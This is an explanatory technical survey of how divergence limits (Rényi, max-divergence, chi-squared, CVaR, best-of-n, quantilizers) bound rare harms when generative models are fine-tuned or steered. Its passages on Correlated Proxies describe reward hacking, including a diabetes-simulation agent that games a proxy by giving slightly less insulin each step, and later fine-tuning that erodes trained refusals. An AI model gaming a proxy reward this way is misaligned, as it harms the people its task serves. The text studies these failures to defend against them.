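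Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019) explain in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events* why rare events need the Rényi divergence D_a. KL is only the mean of the log density ratio ln(q/p). D_a also depends on the ratio's mean square, mean cube and every higher moment, which appear when we expand the average of exp((a−1)·ln(q/p)) in the definition of D_a. If we know D_a for many orders a, we can use the order that gives the lowest bound for each event.

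In the one-dimensional diffusion example, the constant control of √2 and the worst one-nat sampler both have a KL of 1 nat, but their order-2 Rényi divergences are 2 and about 10 nats. For the constant control, D_a = a at every order a. The tightest resulting bound on its probability of X_1 > 5 is 0.025%, at an order of about 3.9. The true probability is 0.017%, while the bound from the KL alone is 8.6%.

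The constant control also has an infinite max-divergence, because its density ratio grows without bound as x increases. Birrell and colleagues call a cap on every density ratio "an untenable restriction in many cases". They wanted to know how wrong a model fitted to 124 battery failure times might be about very early failures. A cap would exclude any alternative in which the probability of early failure falls more slowly, as the failure time approaches zero, than it does in the fitted model. It makes no sense to exclude those alternatives when the true distribution is unknown. But developers choose how to change a generative model, so they can choose changes that keep the density ratio under a cap.

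### Selecting from the reference's own outputs

Best-of-n sampling has such a cap. The chosen reply can be harmful only if at least one of the n replies is, so

δ ≤ 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ nε.

Best-of-16 sampling can make any harm at most 16 times as likely as it is under the reference model, even if the reward model always scores harmful replies highest. It can therefore raise a one-in-a-million harm to at most 0.0016%. Its KL from the reference model is at most 1.84 nats, but another model with that KL could raise the same harm to 16.5%.

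The protection weakens as n grows. At n = 60,000, the largest value Gao and colleagues used, the limit is about 6%. Repeated selection also multiplies the cap, so an agent that picks the better of two actions at each of 20 steps can make a sequence of actions about a million times more likely. If developers train a model to imitate best-of-n to save computation, that model is not guaranteed to stay within the cap.

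Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, mention a related approach to reward hacking, Taylor's 2016 quantilizer. A quantilizer ranks the reference's outputs by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction f. Each output in that fraction becomes 1/f times as likely, and the others become impossible, so δ is at most ε/f. No model that keeps density ratios at or below 1/f has a higher average reward, because the quantilizer raises the probability of the best outputs as far as that cap allows.

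The cap also limits heavy-tailed damage, because the mean of any nonnegative score can rise by at most a factor of 1/f. No KL budget limits the mean of the earlier Pareto score, but a cap with f = 1/16 keeps it below 24.

The cap that provides this safety reduces the achievable reward. If rewards are normal with standard deviation σ, the quantilizer with f = 1/16 gains 1.97σ on average, and best-of-16 gains 1.77σ. The quantilizer's KL is 2.77 nats, and a model with that KL but no cap could gain 2.35σ. Both methods need about 16 reference samples per output.

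### Capping the control of a diffusion model

For diffusion, developers can cap the control instead. Suppose |u|/σ is at most M at every state and time, and the starting distribution stays unchanged. Over a step of length h, the two samplers draw from Gaussians with variance σ²h and means at most Mσh apart. For Gaussians with equal variances, the Rényi divergence of order a is exactly a times the KL, so one step contributes at most aM²h/2. This holds from whatever state the path has reached, so the contributions add up to

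D_a ≤ aM²T/2 = aK, where K = M²T/2.

K is also the largest path KL that the cap allows. With L = ln(1/ε), the event bound becomes

ln δ ≤ (a − 1)(aK − L)/a.

The right side is smallest at a = √(L/K). This is above 1 whenever K is below L, and it gives

δ ≤ exp( −(√L − √K)² ).

For a one-in-a-million harm, the cap compares with an ordinary limit on the path KL as follows:

| K, or KL budget κ | Path KL at most κ | Control capped |
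|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16% | 0.00021% |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 0.00095% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 0.062% |
| 10 | 76% | 74% |

The bound is fairly tight at K = 1. The constant control of √2 reaches the cap and raises the probability of X_1 > 4.75 from one in a million to 0.042%. The worst one-nat sampler violates the cap because its control is 5.3 on a path halfway to its target.

To enforce the cap, developers can run both networks at every step and shrink any control that exceeds it. Limiting ½∫|u|²/σ² dt to K along every path, rather than only on average, gives the same bound and is more flexible, because the sampler can apply larger controls at the steps where steering helps most.

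A small K severely restricts useful changes. The cap applies to the whole vector u, so if a picture consists of 10,000 numbers and K = 1 with T = 1, an equal push on every number can be at most 0.014σ. Raising K loosens this restriction but eventually removes the protection. A cap loose enough to permit the path KL in Uehara and colleagues' DNA experiment, roughly 41 nats, would protect only against events with probability below about 10⁻¹⁸. As with any bound on the path KL, the guarantee also requires developers to deploy the capped sampler with its noise.

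### Capping a language model token by token

*Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) constrains a language model's output during generation to stop it from reproducing copyrighted books. The method combines a large model that may have memorized such books with a small reference model trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. At each token, it finds the distribution closest to the large model's among those whose KL divergence from the small model's is at most a set number of nats. This distribution is a weighted geometric mean of the two models' probabilities.

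The token limits add up to a KL budget for the whole text, which holds on every prompt, not just on average over prompts. Tokens to which the models assign similar probabilities use little of the budget, and the method carries the rest over to later tokens. The method starts with a smaller budget if the prompt contains words that are much more likely under the large model than under the small one, since this suggests memorization.

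He and colleagues also describe a max-divergence version. If k nats are available, each token's probability becomes

min( c·p_large, eᵏ·p_small ),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. No token can become more than eᵏ times likelier than under the small model, and the log-ratios add up over the text. Suppose a single token decides whether a reply is harmful, and the small model gives that token a probability of one in a million. With 1 nat available, the KL version can raise it to 9.5%, while the max-divergence version can raise it only to 0.00027%.

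The KL version of Anchored Decoding protects better against long copied passages. Suppose the small model gives each token of a 100-token passage a probability of e⁻³. A model with an ordinary KL budget of 20 nats could write the passage about 7% of the time. The KL version enforces that budget along every path, which keeps the probability below about 10⁻⁶². The max-divergence version lowers that limit to about 10⁻¹²². But the experiments used budgets from 20 to 4,000 nats for 200 tokens, and above 300 nats neither version guarantees anything about this passage.

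The experiments measured copying directly by comparing continuations of 16 protected novels with the originals. The table shows the best scores among settings that removed at least 75% of the difference in copying between Llama 3.1 70B and the small model. Fluency is scored from 1 to 5, and factuality is the share of claims that a web search supported.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
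| Small model alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| TokenSwap, an earlier method | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |

Generation was only about 1.1 times slower than with Llama alone. The max-divergence version gave a better trade-off between copying and fluency but was less factual. He and colleagues acknowledge that their limits can suppress rare facts that only the large model knows. Any cap on density ratios has this drawback, because a useful fact can be just as unlikely under the reference as a harmful reply. Like the pessimistic imitator, the method depends on a trustworthy reference, and the small model may have learned famous quotations from openly licensed pages.

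### Penalizing the chi-squared divergence

A developer who wants to keep ordinary reward training can replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence, χ² = exp(D₂) − 1. Laidlaw and colleagues use χ² to guarantee true reward. Suppose the proxy and the true reward have correlation c over the reference's outputs, and measure each gain in standard deviations under the reference. Then

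true gain ≥ (1/c)·( proxy gain − √((1 − c²)·χ²) ).

This holds because the standardized proxy equals c times the standardized true reward plus an uncorrelated remainder with variance 1 − c². By the earlier Cauchy–Schwarz bound, the remainder's average can shift by at most √((1 − c²)·χ²). For example, if c = 0.8 and χ² = 1, the remainder contributes at most 0.6 to a proxy gain of 0.9, so the true reward has risen by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.375 standard deviations. This guarantee covers many heavy-tailed errors that a KL budget does not.

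A penalty of β·χ² also has a safer optimum than the KL penalty. Setting the derivative of the penalized objective to zero gives

q(x)/p(x) = (r(x) − ν)/(2β)

where this is positive, and zero elsewhere. The constant ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. The density ratio now grows linearly with the reward instead of exponentially, and for rewards with range R it is at most 1 + R/(2β).

| β, with R = 1 | Largest ratio, KL penalty | Largest ratio, χ² penalty |
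|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 6 |
| 0.001 | about 10⁴³⁴ | 501 |

The two weights are roughly comparable, since χ² is about twice the KL for small changes. Imperfect training can also raise the probability of a rare harm less under a χ² penalty. If training at β = 0.1 ends 0.01 short of the best possible objective, the probability of a harm with ε = 10⁻⁶ is at most 0.03 percentage points above its value at the optimum. With a KL penalty, the same shortfall allows a harm that is one in a million at the optimum to reach 1.2%.

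A χ² penalty permits a much smaller range of changes than a KL penalty. A model with a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference has a χ² divergence of at least 22,025. With rewards between 0 and 1, moving that far can improve the penalized objective only if the penalty coefficient β is below about 0.00005.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five settings, including a chatbot trained on a small reward model and judged by a larger one. They also compared penalties on the agent's choice of action in each state with penalties on how often it visits each state. The two are equivalent for a chatbot, but an agent's small changes in action can add up. In a diabetes simulation, an agent that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the reference's actions but left glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

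| True reward | Chatbot | Diabetes (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 16.37 | −72.6 |
| No penalty | 9.16 | −599.0 |
| KL on actions | 16.81 | −73.4 |
| χ² on actions | 16.94 | −74.8 |
| KL on states and actions | – | −48.9 |
| χ² on states and actions | – | −47.6 |

In the diabetes simulation, the improvement came from penalizing visited states, and the choice of divergence mattered much less. The chatbot's advantage from χ² was also small compared with the variation between the KL runs. The table uses the best penalty weight for each method, and choosing it this way requires access to the true reward. None of the experiments measured rare harms. For agents, the method estimates density ratios with a classifier trained to tell the two models' behavior apart. If the training data contains no examples of a rare harm, the classifier cannot estimate its ratio well.

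Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend the same divergence for models trained on a fixed set of human preferences, where they show that KL is too weak to prevent overfitting. They change one line of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They prove that the amount of data the modified method needs depends on how well the data cover the policy one hopes to match, rather than every possible policy.

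### Optimizing the worst outputs

Another approach keeps the KL penalty but changes the reward. Wang, De Santi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Tail-Aware Generative Optimization via Flow Model Fine-Tuning*, maximize the average reward of the worst fraction f of outputs, known as the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), minus β times the KL. Their method has two stages. It first uses samples from the reference to find the threshold t that maximizes

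t + β ln E_p[ exp( −max(t − r, 0)/(βf) ) ].

It then fine-tunes the model once, in the ordinary way, with a new reward of −max(t − r, 0)/f, which is zero for every output above the threshold and falls steeply below it.

At the exact optimum, the probability of every output above the threshold is multiplied by the same factor, and no output's probability rises by more than that. The factor is (1 − f) divided by the share of reference outputs above the threshold. If f = 0.2 and 40% of reference outputs score above the threshold, the factor is 2. By contrast, ordinary fine-tuning with a small β can make the highest-scoring outputs far more likely. Below the threshold, an output's probability shrinks very quickly as its score falls. In the same example with β = 0.1, the probability of an output 0.5 below the threshold is multiplied by 2·e⁻²⁵.

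This helps only if the reward gives harmful outputs low scores. A harmful output with a high score lies above the threshold, and its probability rises along with those of the good outputs. The objective also does little to steer training toward finding rare harms. For rewards between 0 and 1, a one-in-a-million harm can change the average of the worst 20% by at most 0.000005.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on a model of human preferences and compared their method with Adjoint Matching on the ordinary reward, using the same amount of compute for both.

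| Model | Average reward | Average of worst 20% | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.271 | −1.147 | 0.350 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.852 | −0.370 | 0.306 |
| Tail-aware reward | 0.850 | −0.306 | 0.289 |

Most of the improvement in the worst images came from ordinary fine-tuning. The tail-aware reward added a further 0.064, about twice the reported uncertainty of either value, and slightly reduced diversity.

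*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) presents a method with a similar goal that doesn't change the model's weights. At each denoising step, the sampler generates several candidates and selects among them using estimates of the final cost. The objective combines the average cost with the CVaR and includes a path KL penalty.

Liang and Yu also show that finding the threshold can be harder than Wang and colleagues state. According to Wang and colleagues' theorem, the function in the first stage has a single peak, but Liang and Yu prove that this can fail when the reference's rewards form two separate clusters. A search that only climbs uphill could then stop at the wrong threshold. They add a quadratic term that restores a single optimum but introduces a small bias.

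On synthetic data, 19.4% of the original model's samples exceeded a chosen cost. Ordinary selection reduced this to 1.95%, and the tail-aware version produced no such samples. For Stable Diffusion, the average aesthetic score of the worst images rose only from 5.52 to 5.53.

Their theoretical guarantee bounds only the total variation distance between the sampler's outputs and its target. Even when that distance is small, a harm that is rare under the target can be many times more common in the outputs. The bound also multiplies errors in the cost estimates by a factor that can be very large. If costs have a range of 1, β = 0.1 and the objective is purely the average of the worst 20%, the factor includes e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹.

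### Preparing for later fine-tuning

A model that behaves well today may lose its safeguards when someone fine-tunes it for another task. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, train for this possibility with a method called FRPO. It maximizes the lowest average reward that any later model Q could have within a KL budget of ρ from the current model q. Applying the Donsker–Varadhan bound to the negative of the reward gives, for every λ > 0,

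E_Q[r] ≥ −λ ln E_q[ exp(−r/λ) ] − λρ.

FRPO fixes λ and maximizes the first term on the right, minus the usual KL penalty to the reference. A small λ gives low-reward replies more weight, and as λ grows the method becomes ordinary GRPO.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B models trained with FRPO and GRPO each solved 73% of problems on a mathematics benchmark. After further training on code, accuracy fell to 42.3% for the GRPO model and 64.5% for the FRPO model with λ = 2, though their coding scores were almost the same. In separate tests, chatbots trained with FRPO to refuse harmful requests kept more of their refusals after fine-tuning on general instructions or school mathematics. GRPO had the higher safety reward when fine-tuning had changed the model only a little, because it optimizes the average reward without preparing for later changes.

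The theorem does not cover most of the fine-tuning in these tests. Its budget limits the KL of whole replies, but Sabbaghi and colleagues choose λ from the KL per token, which they expect to be between 0.02 and 0.3 nats. At 0.3 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a KL of 60 nats. The objective is also still an average over replies, so rare harms have little influence on it. If λ = 0.2 and the reward is 0 for harmful replies and 1 for all others, a one-in-a-million harm lowers the objective by only 0.00003.
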